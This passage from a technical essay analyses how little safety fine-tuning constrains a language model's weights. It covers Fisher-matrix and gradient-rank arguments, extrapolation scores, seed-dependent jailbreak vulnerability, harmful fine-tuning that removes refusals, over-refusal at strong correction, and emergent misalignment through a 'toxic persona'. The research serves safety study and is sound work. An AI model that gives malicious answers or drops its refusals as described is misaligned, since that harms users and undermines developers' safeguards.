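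Only the decay within the first 100 eigenvalues can be informative. If the 100 gradients had equal lengths and pointed in unrelated directions, the largest of these eigenvalues would be less than twice the smallest, and the curve would be nearly flat up to the hundredth before dropping to zero. A steep fall well before the hundredth therefore shows that the gradients point in related directions or differ greatly in length. For example, if ten completions had gradients ten times as long as the rest, ten eigenvalues would be about 100 times as large as the others, even if all the gradients pointed in unrelated directions.

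Even when the eigenvalues fall steeply after the first, the remaining directions can together account for most of the curvature. Suppose each gradient has length 1, with 30% of its squared length along one shared direction and 70% along a direction of its own. With 100 examples, the largest eigenvalue is 0.307 and the other 99 are 0.007 each. The first is 44 times as large as any of the others, but the other 99 together make up more than two thirds of the total curvature. Reaching 90% of the total takes 86 directions with 100 examples and 858 with 1,000, because every new example adds a direction.

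The estimate also differs from the Fisher matrix in the formula because Springer and colleagues computed the gradients on the responses in the dataset, whereas the formula uses responses sampled from the model. Their version is called the empirical Fisher. In the one-weight model, suppose the probability of refusal, $p$, is 50 times that of compliance, and every response in the data is a refusal. The empirical value is then $(1-p)^2$, or about 0.0004, which is one-fiftieth of the true value. Responses to which the model assigns low probability can instead make the estimate too large, because their gradients are large.

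The limit of 100 likewise comes from using one response per request. The true Fisher matrix averages over all the responses the model might give, so its rank can be far above 100 even with only 100 requests. Summing the token gradients within each response loses further directions. If the 100 responses had 30 tokens each, the loss would depend on 3,000 token probabilities, but the estimate could detect at most 100 directions.

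An appendix to the paper gives a theoretical argument for the low rank. It assumes that the error signals that training sends back through a layer lie in a space of only $r$ dimensions. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $m$ columns, the Fisher matrix then has rank at most $rm$. If $r$ is 10 and $m$ is 4,096, the limit is 40,960 directions. That is a small share of the weight matrix's 16.8 million dimensions but still a large number, and a real layer may not satisfy the assumption exactly.

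### Predicting damage from the Fisher matrix

A more direct test of whether these directions matter for safety is to check whether movement along them accompanies unsafe behaviour. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets that ranged from dialogue summaries to explicitly harmful answers. For each update, they computed an overlap score, $d^\top \hat{F} d$, in the same projected space. This score is twice the divergence that the Fisher formula predicts.

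After full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful data and for two sets of bad financial and medical advice than for the benign sets. The exception was a set of 100 harmless-looking instructions that earlier researchers had chosen for their tendency to damage safety. It raised the harmfulness of the three-billion-weight model's answers from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but its overlap score was close to those of the benign sets. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness in either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that the original Fisher matrix is less reliable in this case because LoRA creates new dominant patterns.

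The results from full fine-tuning suggest that the estimated matrix contains some information about safety. However, they don't separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its length, because the score grows with the square of the length. Dividing the score by the squared length would show whether the harmful updates pointed more towards the sensitive directions or were simply larger. A Fisher matrix computed from 100 ordinary answers would help test whether those directions are specific to safety. If it predicted the damage equally well, they would be directions that affect the model's behaviour in general.

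### The gradient of a refusal

Zhang and colleagues instead looked for low-dimensional structure in the gradient of the loss on a refusal. They applied singular value decomposition to the gradient for each weight matrix. The table gives the share of the gradient's squared length in its strongest components.

| Components kept | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
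|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They interpret the concentration as evidence that only a limited set of directions corrects unsafe behaviour. But a gradient, like an update, is a single direction in weight space, so its singular values do not measure how many directions have high curvature.

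The length of the text also limits the gradient's rank. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) prove in *Backward Lens* that the gradient from a sequence of $n$ tokens has rank at most $n$ in any weight matrix. The request and refusal that Zhang and colleagues used for one-shot repair total about 25 tokens, plus some formatting. If the total is 35, the gradient has at most 35 components per matrix. If all 35 were equal, 20 of them would contain 57% of the squared length, so the components need to be only moderately uneven for the largest 20 to contain around 90%. The same limit applies to a harmless exchange of the same length.

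It is unclear whether the table describes a single example or a batch of refusals, but a batch is more likely. Although Zhang and colleagues define the gradient for one example, 100 components should contain all of such a gradient unless the example began with a long system prompt. Even a long prompt would not explain why 1,000 components contain only 99% of the gradient in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and rounding errors should be far smaller than 1%.

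That would make the concentration more impressive, since 256 refusals contain thousands of tokens and their average gradient could have full rank. But individual gradients can differ considerably even when their average is concentrated, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

The overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 between the gradient of one refusal and the average over 256 raises a similar problem. It is the share of the smaller set of output patterns that lies within the larger. For two unrelated sets with $k_1$ and $k_2$ patterns in $m$ dimensions, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give the expected overlap as

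$$\frac{\max(k_1, k_2)}{m}.$$

How strong the evidence from an overlap of 0.75 is depends on how many patterns Zhang and colleagues kept from each gradient. Their formula divides by the ranks of the two sets but does not show where they cut the sets off. If they kept only the 20 strongest patterns, the overlap expected by chance would be 20/4,096, or about 0.005, and 0.75 would be very strong evidence. If they kept every pattern, the average gradient could span nearly all 4,096 dimensions, and the overlap expected by chance would be close to 1.

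### A correction with 20 components

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues repaired damaged models by adding a truncated gradient directly to the weights:

$$W' = W - c\,\eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here $s_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ come from the gradient of the refusal, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. With $c = 1$, the correction is an ordinary gradient descent step restricted to the $k$ strongest components in each matrix. They report that 20 components restored safety to its level before the harmful fine-tuning, though they write in an appendix that refusal rates nearly matched the original at 50. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate dropped sharply once $c$ exceeded 0.8. Above about 1.2, the model began to refuse too many harmless requests.

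Zhang and colleagues call the result an intrinsic dimension below 20. Li and colleagues use that term for random subspaces, whereas here the refusal determines the subspace. The figure is also per matrix, and 20 components in each of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 224 attention and MLP matrices make 4,480 in all, so the result does not mean that 20 directions in weight space are enough.

The gradient fixes all of these components, and for a given $k$ the only adjustable number is $c$, so the correction moves the model along a single line in weight space. This shows how easy this kind of damage is to repair, but we can't infer from it how many other directions would also damage safety. If the gradient came from one exchange of 35 tokens, 20 components would make up most of it and 50 would make up all of it.

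The same paper explains the speed of the repair with a theorem. If the curvature has a low effective rank, defined as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, the number of training steps depends on that rank instead of on the number of weights. Consistent with this, repair took at most ten passes over the one example in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. But Zhang and colleagues infer the low effective rank from the singular values of the gradient, which do not measure curvature. Effective rank also differs from effective dimension and has no tolerance. For the five eigenvalues in the earlier table, the effective rank is 1.11, less than half of the effective dimension at $\alpha = 1$.

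### Separating safety from sampling

Any claim that safe behaviour depends on unusually few directions needs a comparison with other behaviour. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing one. It reports that the gradients of safety examples lie in a low-rank subspace, while those of ordinary tasks spread over many more dimensions. There could be a simpler explanation for this contrast, because refusals are more repetitive than solutions to mathematics problems and often shorter. Copies of any stock sentence would produce similar gradients, and shorter responses lower the highest possible rank of their gradients.

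Ponkshe and colleagues ran more thorough controls, though they studied finished updates instead of gradients or Fisher matrices. They took the strongest output patterns from the updates that alignment or safety training had made to five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay within those patterns. For comparison, they did the same with random patterns.

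The mathematics updates and the harmful updates each had about the same share of their squared length in the safety patterns as in random subspaces of equal size. The safety patterns had more influence on behaviour than random ones in both kinds of training. Keeping the safety patterns improved mathematics more than keeping random ones did, and it also made harmful training more harmful. The differences could be small. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full harmful update raised a five-point harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07, while keeping three quarters of the patterns gave 3.66 for the strongest ones and 3.56 for random ones.

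Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with one another. In models trained only on safe responses, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update, not with the harmful one. They conclude that the strongest patterns are generally influential and not specific to safety. Zhou and colleagues report the opposite in *LSSF*, where they describe a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general capabilities. Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing because they compared against random subspaces and harmless training, at least for the patterns that stand out in an update. Their comparison doesn't show whether a Fisher matrix would identify other directions.

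Comparing the Fisher matrices for three datasets with equal numbers of examples of equal length could settle much of this. The first would pair harmful requests with refusals, the second harmless requests with ordinary answers, and the third harmless requests with stock replies as repetitive as the refusals. If the effective dimension for the refusals were lower than for the ordinary answers but about the same as for the stock replies, the cause would be repetition. Only a clear difference between the refusals and the stock replies would point to something specific to safety.

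The experimenter would also vary the number of examples from 100 to perhaps 3,200, using the average Fisher matrix and keeping $\alpha$ fixed. The effective dimension would level off if the number of sensitive directions were really limited. If it kept growing, the low rank at 100 examples would mostly be due to the small sample. Using responses sampled from the model would avoid the errors of the empirical Fisher, and sampling several responses per request would show how much one response had missed.

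The eigenvalues of the estimate can be computed without building a matrix with billions of rows. The nonzero ones are the same as those of a much smaller table, which contains the inner product of every pair of gradients, divided by the number of gradients. For 3,200 gradients, that table has 3,200 rows and columns. Summing the inner products over all the weight matrices would also give a count for weight space as a whole. That count can be very different from the sum of the counts for the separate matrices. In a model with 200 weight matrices, 100 gradients can produce up to 100 directions in each, or 20,000 in total, but they span no more than 100 directions in weight space.

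## What free directions do on unfamiliar inputs

On inputs unlike the safety data, moving the weights in a free direction may have no effect on the model's behaviour, or it may turn a refusal into compliance. Free directions matter for safety only if they change the model's behaviour on some inputs.

### Directions that change nothing and directions that change new inputs

Some directions are free because of the network's architecture. If a model computes $w_1w_2x$, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves its output the same for every input $x$. If it computes $(w_1+w_2)x$, moving the weights any distance along (1, −1) also leaves the output unchanged. No amount of data can pin down such directions, because moving along them never changes the model's behaviour.

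Transformers have symmetries like this on a larger scale. In each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one matrix reduces the information from each token to lists of 128 numbers, and another matrix expands them again. We can mix the numbers in a list in any reversible way without changing the output, as long as we undo the mixing in the second matrix. This gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 free directions for each of the model's 256 lists, or about 4.2 million in total. That is 0.05% of its eight billion weights, so this symmetry accounts for very few of the free directions in the Jacobian count.

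Other directions have no effect on the safety data but a large effect on other inputs. Llama-3.1-8B has a list of 4,096 weights for each of its 128,000 tokens, and looks up a token's list whenever that token appears in the input. If the safety data contain only 3,000 different tokens, the other 125,000 lists contain 512 million weights that cannot affect the safety loss. Changing them would alter how the model processes any text with those tokens, including most text in some other languages.

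Weights that get zero gradient from the safety data keep the useful values they learned in pretraining, apart from any weight decay during fine-tuning. Pretraining may therefore have already determined a direction that the safety data leave free.

Many directions lie between these extremes and change most outputs very slightly. Maddox and colleagues, whose effective dimension gave a graded count of pinned directions, also tested the remaining directions. They trained a network with 2,181 weights to separate points on a two-dimensional spiral, then moved its weights at random within the 500 directions of lowest curvature. A step half as long as the trained weight vector did not change how the network classified any point. In the three directions of highest curvature, a step about a hundredth of that length clearly moved the boundary between the classes.

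Maddox and colleagues repeated the test on a network with about 62,000 weights that classified small photographs from CIFAR-10. Random steps that avoided the 200 directions of highest curvature left the network's predicted labels unchanged for more than 99% of the images in both the training and test data. They conclude that the undetermined directions contain no additional information about the function the network computes.

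The experiments show that a typical free direction is harmless on ordinary inputs, but a few exceptions could still cause harm on the unusual inputs that matter for safety. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiments could not detect directions that matter only for other kinds of input. A random step is also a weak test of any single direction. If just one of the roughly 61,800 free directions controlled the response to some unfamiliar input, a random step would typically have only about 1/250 of its length along that direction.

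### A refusal rule with two features

The two-weight model from the background section shows how a free direction can affect safety. Let the two inputs describe a request, with $h=1$ if it is harmful and $e=1$ if it is in English, and 0 otherwise. The model computes a refusal score

$$s = w_1h + w_2e,$$

where 1 means refuse and 0 means comply. If the training data contain only harmful English requests with target 1, they require $w_1+w_2=1$ and leave $w_1-w_2$ free. All of these settings fit the data perfectly:

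| Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Harmful, English | Harmful, French | Harmless, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The model in the first row has learned to refuse harmful requests, and the one in the third row has learned to refuse English. The score for a harmful French request equals $w_1$, which can be any number. Ten thousand more harmful English requests would not help, because each would repeat the same equation. (Gradient descent does not choose among the solutions at random, since it leaves $w_1-w_2$ at its starting value.)

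Adding one harmless English request with target 0 forces $w_2=0$ and hence $w_1=1$, so the model also refuses harmful requests in French. A harmful French request with target 1 would have the same effect. In this model, harmless English examples can therefore produce the right behaviour in a language absent from the training data.

This works only because the model has no other features. Suppose we add a constant $b$, so that the score is $w_1h+w_2e+b$. The harmful and harmless English requests now require $w_1=1$ and $w_2+b=0$, but they don't determine $b$. A harmful French request scores $1+b$ and a harmless one scores $b$, so a model with $b=-1$ would comply with both. Only an example in another language can rule out such a model. A language model has many features that stay constant across a small safety dataset, and each could leave a weight undetermined in the same way.

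Adding the missing kind of example can also work in a real model. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights. Its developers had tested refusals about chemical agents using the same request template as the safety data. When they switched to new phrasings, the model refused 34 of 64 requests. After they added the missing kind of example, it refused all 64, and this held across random seeds. In the next round of training, however, when the user stated a wrong number, the model gave between 21 and 29 correct answers out of 36 across three seeds.

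### The extrapolation score

In a large model we can't list the features, but we can estimate how much the training data leave open for a particular input. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, proposed a score for this. They start from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and sort its eigenvectors by curvature. Those after the first $m$ count as flat, and they form the columns of a matrix $U$. For a new input $x'$, let $g(x')$ be the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to the weights. The extrapolation score is the length of the part of this gradient that lies in the flat subspace:

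$$\mathcal{E}(x') = \|U^\top g(x')\|.$$

To see what it measures, take a random weight change $\delta$ within the flat subspace, with average zero and variance $\epsilon$ in every flat direction. Its covariance matrix is $\epsilon UU^\top$. Each such change gives another model that fits the training data almost equally well. To first order, the prediction on $x'$ changes by $g(x')\cdot\delta$, and the variance of that change is

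$$g(x')^\top(\epsilon UU^\top)g(x') = \epsilon\,\|U^\top g(x')\|^2 = \epsilon\,\mathcal{E}(x')^2.$$

The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\mathcal{E}(x')$. The score is proportional to the spread of predictions among equally good models close to the trained one.

In the first version of the refusal rule, trained only on harmful English requests, the flat direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the gradient of the score on a request is $(h,e)$. A harmful English request has the gradient (1, 1), so its extrapolation score is 0. A harmful French request has the gradient (1, 0) and an extrapolation score of 0.71. Adding the harmless English example leaves no flat directions, so the extrapolation score drops to 0 for every request.

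The formula also separates the two kinds of free direction. Moving along a symmetry of the network doesn't change any prediction, so every gradient is orthogonal to that direction and it adds nothing to the score. Only a small share of the free directions can matter for a particular set of test inputs. If 200 new requests each have one refuse-or-comply score, the gradients of those scores span at most 200 dimensions. To first order, at least 7,999,999,800 of eight billion directions therefore have no effect on those scores, but the other 200 or fewer could still change all of them. So even if most free directions do nothing, the safety data could leave the response to every new request undetermined.

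To compare the extrapolation score with the behaviour of real ensembles, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of four small datasets, varying only the random seed. They correlated each test input's average score with the standard deviation of its 20 predictions. The correlations were 0.50 for diabetes, 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.76 for abalone and 0.87 for wine quality. Although the score describes only small changes around a single solution, it gave a fair idea of where separately trained networks disagreed.

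The score above gave mixed results on larger networks trained on photographs of faces. In one experiment, every man in the training images wore glasses and no woman did, or the reverse. The network, trained to predict sex, misclassified 98% of new images that broke this pattern. The score ranked a random one of these images above a random ordinary image only 36% of the time (an AUC of 0.36), while guessing would do so 50% of the time. A variant based on the gradient of the loss reached an AUC of 0.77. On two other tasks, which used a different label, neither version did better than 0.58.

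An error rate of 98% means that the network was relying on glasses. If most training runs produce networks that rely on the same feature, their predictions will agree and still be wrong. The score estimates how far equally good models disagree, so a developer can't take agreement as proof that the model learned the intended rule.

Applying the method to a language model also raises a storage problem. Madras and colleagues found the flat subspace by computing the $m$ steepest eigenvectors and removing their span from the gradient, with $m=3{,}000$ for the face images. For a model with eight billion weights, that many eigenvectors would take 96 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Madras and colleagues left larger models to future work. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) later applied the score to a network that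 recognises phases of quantum matter and has only about a thousand weights. We can't tell from either study how well the score would work for refusals in a model with billions of weights.

For a small safety dataset there is a shortcut. If each refusal contributes one number, such as the log-odds of refusing, the pinned directions at zero tolerance are those spanned by the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$ of these numbers. The rest of a new request's gradient $g$ has the squared length

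$$\mathcal{E}^2 = g\cdot g - k^\top K^{-1}k,$$

where $K$ is the table of inner products between the training gradients and $k$ lists their inner products with $g$. (The formula assumes that no training gradient is a combination of the others.) In the refusal rule, the single training gradient (1, 1) gives $K=2$, and a harmful French request gives $k=1$ and $g\cdot g=1$. The result is 1/2, the square of 0.71.

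With 256 refusals, $K$ has only 256 rows and columns. An experimenter could shorten the gradients by random projection, as Springer and colleagues did for the Fisher matrix, and compute the score for harmful requests in many languages. Dividing the score by $g\cdot g$ would give the share of each gradient that the safety data leave free. If the requests with a high share were also the ones the model answered after safety training, the free directions would help explain the gaps in coverage. A high share alone would not mean the model complies, because pretraining may already have made refusal likely.

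### Underspecification in earlier models

The wider problem is underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the usual source (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). If those models behave differently on inputs from other sources, a developer can't tell from the usual test which kind they have.

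Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of an infection $D$. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so case counts from this period determine only that difference. Both $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ days and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. At the peak of the epidemic, though, about 30% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and less than 5% with the second.

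D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the training data had determined the response to brightness changes much more tightly than the response to pixelation.

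D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in language models. From five pretraining runs of BERT, they made 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They also measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men, and correlated this with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. Those correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

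In a theoretical analysis of a simple network, a small shift in the inputs designed against one trained copy could roughly triple that copy's error. The same shift hardly affected another copy that was equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Jailbreaks that work on one model and fail on another may exploit a similar difference.

Fine-tuning alone produced an even wider spread. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary examples varied only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, where the model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

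Some of these differences come from separate solutions rather than from steps along free directions around one solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later research on the same 100 models, which found that models that had learned to use syntax lay in a separate basin of the loss from models that relied on shared words. Small steps within one basin do not lead to the other, so the extrapolation score would miss the alternative solution.

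Some variation between seeds is only noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two BERT models on the MRPC paraphrase task. BERT-Base's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For BERT-Large the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real. Test-set noise can also affect attack success rates. If 10 of 100 test requests are borderline and the answer to each flips at random between runs, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, even if all the runs are equally safe overall. That is too small to explain a range from 0% to 66.2%.

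### Random seeds and safety in recent language models

The random seed also affects how much safety a model loses in later training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions with no safety-related questions, using five seeds. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed.

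The nine-point gap between seeds was the most extreme among about twenty combinations of model, dataset and training length. Randomness in how the models chose their words could alone produce a gap of four or five points between the highest and lowest of five runs. The seed probably made a real difference, but one smaller than nine points. Since the fine-tuning data contained no refusals, the result is about the loss of safety and does not measure how much freedom safety data leave.

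*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tests safety training itself. The researchers trained 150 models with a billion weights each, using 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining seeds per dataset, and two seeds for the further training. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers correlated the per-prompt non-refusal rates between pairs of models. They had removed test prompts that overlapped with the training data, and they corrected the correlations for sampling noise.

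| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Seed of the further training | 0.984 |
| Seed of pretraining | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |

The seed for the further training controlled only the order of the examples. Changing it had almost no effect on which jailbreaks worked. It had more effect on how often they worked, accounting for about 19% of the variance in average non-refusal rates between models. Changing the pretraining seed had a far larger effect on which jailbreaks worked. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same in 67% of pairs of models that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs pretrained on the same data with different seeds.

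Rerunning pretraining with the same seed did not fully reproduce a model's weaknesses. The weaknesses of the reruns and the original correlated at only 0.844, although all the runs started from identical weights and saw the data in the same order. Tiny numerical differences in the computation had grown into different weaknesses, and these differences remained after more than a million examples of further training. When the researchers replaced the safety examples with others from public datasets, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that did not was almost unchanged.

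The pretraining run therefore determined much of what this training did not, but this training used a large dataset. To measure what a small dataset leaves undetermined, an experimenter could train one base model on the same 256 refusals with ten seeds, then compare the spread in attack success rates on new English requests with the spread on translations and jailbreaks. In other fine-tuning tasks, smaller datasets tend to give less stable results. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks and found that agreement on individual predictions ranged from 67.6% to 98.1% and correlated moderately (0.41) with training set size.

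Pretraining also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in an artificial setting. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then trained each model to compute angles between pairs of cities, using problems whose cities were all in the Americas or all outside them. On new problems of the same kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. On problems that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

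They also tried to transfer this ability from a good model to two poor ones. Training the poor models to match the good one's output probabilities on the pretraining text left them at about 7% on the mixed problems. Training them to match its internal activations raised this to 27% and 28%. In this case, constraining the internal representation partly pinned down the directions that mattered for the mixed problems, which the extra constraints on outputs had not done. If safety training works similarly, adding more refusals of the same kind may increase coverage less than one would expect from their number.

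Models can differ in free directions even when they refuse equally often. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines versions of one model that differed only in the text they saw at the end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, six versions were statistically indistinguishable in refusal from a seventh. After all of them went through the same preference training, five of the six diverged from the seventh.

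Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models from different pretraining seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, so seeds may continue to matter for unusual requests. The jailbreak comparison only covered models up to a billion weights, and we don't know whether the differences it found would shrink in a model a hundred times larger.

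Varying the random seed also finds only the solutions that ordinary training reaches, so D'Amour and colleagues regard such experiments as a conservative test. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Such solutions may be rare, or there may be many that these schedules don't reach. The models' internal activations before fine-tuning did predict how aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards, which again suggests that much of the outcome depends on the starting model.

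## What chooses among the solutions the data allow

Many solutions fit a small dataset, but the one that training reaches is far from random. When a model stays close to its linear approximation, we can work out exactly which solution plain gradient descent reaches.

### The nearest solution

In the linear approximation, the gradient of the loss is $J^\top e$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the dataset and $e$ lists the slope of the loss for each training output. Every step of gradient descent is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of $J$, and so is the whole update:

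$$\delta = J^\top c$$

for some list of numbers $c$. For any $n$ in the null space, $n\cdot\delta = (Jn)\cdot c = 0$, so training does not move the weights along the null space at all.

No shorter update therefore has the same effect on the training outputs. Any other update with that effect equals $\delta + n$ for some $n$ in the null space, and its squared length is $\|\delta\|^2 + \|n\|^2$. If the loss is squared error and training runs to convergence, the model ends at the solution nearest to its pretrained weights. Cross-entropy never reaches its minimum, but wherever training stops, the model's weights are the nearest to the pretrained weights that give those training outputs.

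The same algebra determines what happens on a new input $x'$. With squared error, the output after training is

$$f(x') = f_0(x') + k^\top K^{-1} r,$$

where $f_0(x')$ is the pretrained model's output and $r$ is the required change in the training outputs. As before, $K$ contains the inner products between the training gradients, and $k$ their inner products with the gradient for $x'$. If $k$ is zero, the model keeps its pretrained behaviour on $x'$. If not, the training examples carry the new output along with them. An output that the data leave unconstrained is therefore not arbitrary. In the two-feature refusal rule, for example, weights that start at (0.8, 0) end at (0.9, 0.1), which gives harmful French requests a refusal score of 0.9.

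How far a change spreads depends on the features the pretrained model already has. Suppose we fine-tune a model to give bad medical advice. Let its tendency to answer badly be $3u + v$ on medical questions and $3u$ on all others, where $u$ is a general weight, $v$ is a medical one, and both start at 0. The factor of 3 represents a strong general feature for bad answers that the model already has. The training data require only that $3u + v = 1$.

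| Solution $(u, v)$ | Medical questions | Other questions | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| (0.33, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Gradient descent ends at (0.3, 0.1), the nearest solution, and the model answers badly almost everywhere. If the medical feature were the strong one, so that the tendencies were $u + 3v$ and $u$, the same training would raise the tendency on other questions to only 0.1.

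### Adaptive optimisers and LoRA

This argument also holds with momentum and small batches, because the update is still a sum of training gradients. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes the argument because it divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. In the medical example, Adam moves $u$ and $v$ equally and ends at (0.25, 0.25). The tendency on other questions rises to 0.75 instead of 0.9, and the weights have moved partly along a free direction. A weight whose gradient is zero on all the training data still does not move, apart from weight decay.

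LoRA also changes the path. Its matrix $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at random. The first step of full fine-tuning changes the full matrix $W$ by $-\eta G$, where $G$ is the gradient for $W$, while LoRA's first step changes it by $-\eta G A^\top A$. A first step on a training input $x$ therefore changes the layer's output on a new input $x'$ in proportion to $(Ax)\cdot(Ax')$ under LoRA, instead of $x\cdot x'$ under full fine-tuning.

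Because $A$ reduces each input to $r$ numbers, unrelated inputs can become similar. For random inputs with 4,096 entries, reducing them to 32 numbers raises the typical cosine similarity from 0.016 to about 0.18, and reducing them to a single number makes it always 1 or −1. In its first steps, a low-rank adapter can therefore affect inputs that full fine-tuning would barely affect. Training soon changes $A$ too, so we can't use this calculation to predict where a long run ends.

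### Emergent misalignment

In the best-studied case of a narrow dataset with broad effects, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. Control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, did not show the effect (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

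The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original researchers selected after seeing the results, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made models broadly misaligned, although a reward contains much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

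They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens such personas because the personas make those answers more probable. The persona also affects many other answers, so it corresponds to the general weight $u$ in the medical example.

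### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow task

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior. To find out why this does not happen, Soligo, Turner and colleagues first fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice (*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, 2026). The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

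Adding good advice on other subjects did not separate bad medical advice from broad misalignment well. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Broad misalignment disappeared at a dilution of 1 to 12, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A penalty on change outside medicine worked better. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the medical examples into parallel ones in other fields, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. They then trained on the combined loss

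$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{other}},$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical advice, $D_{\text{other}}$ is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the other examples, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training does not find it.

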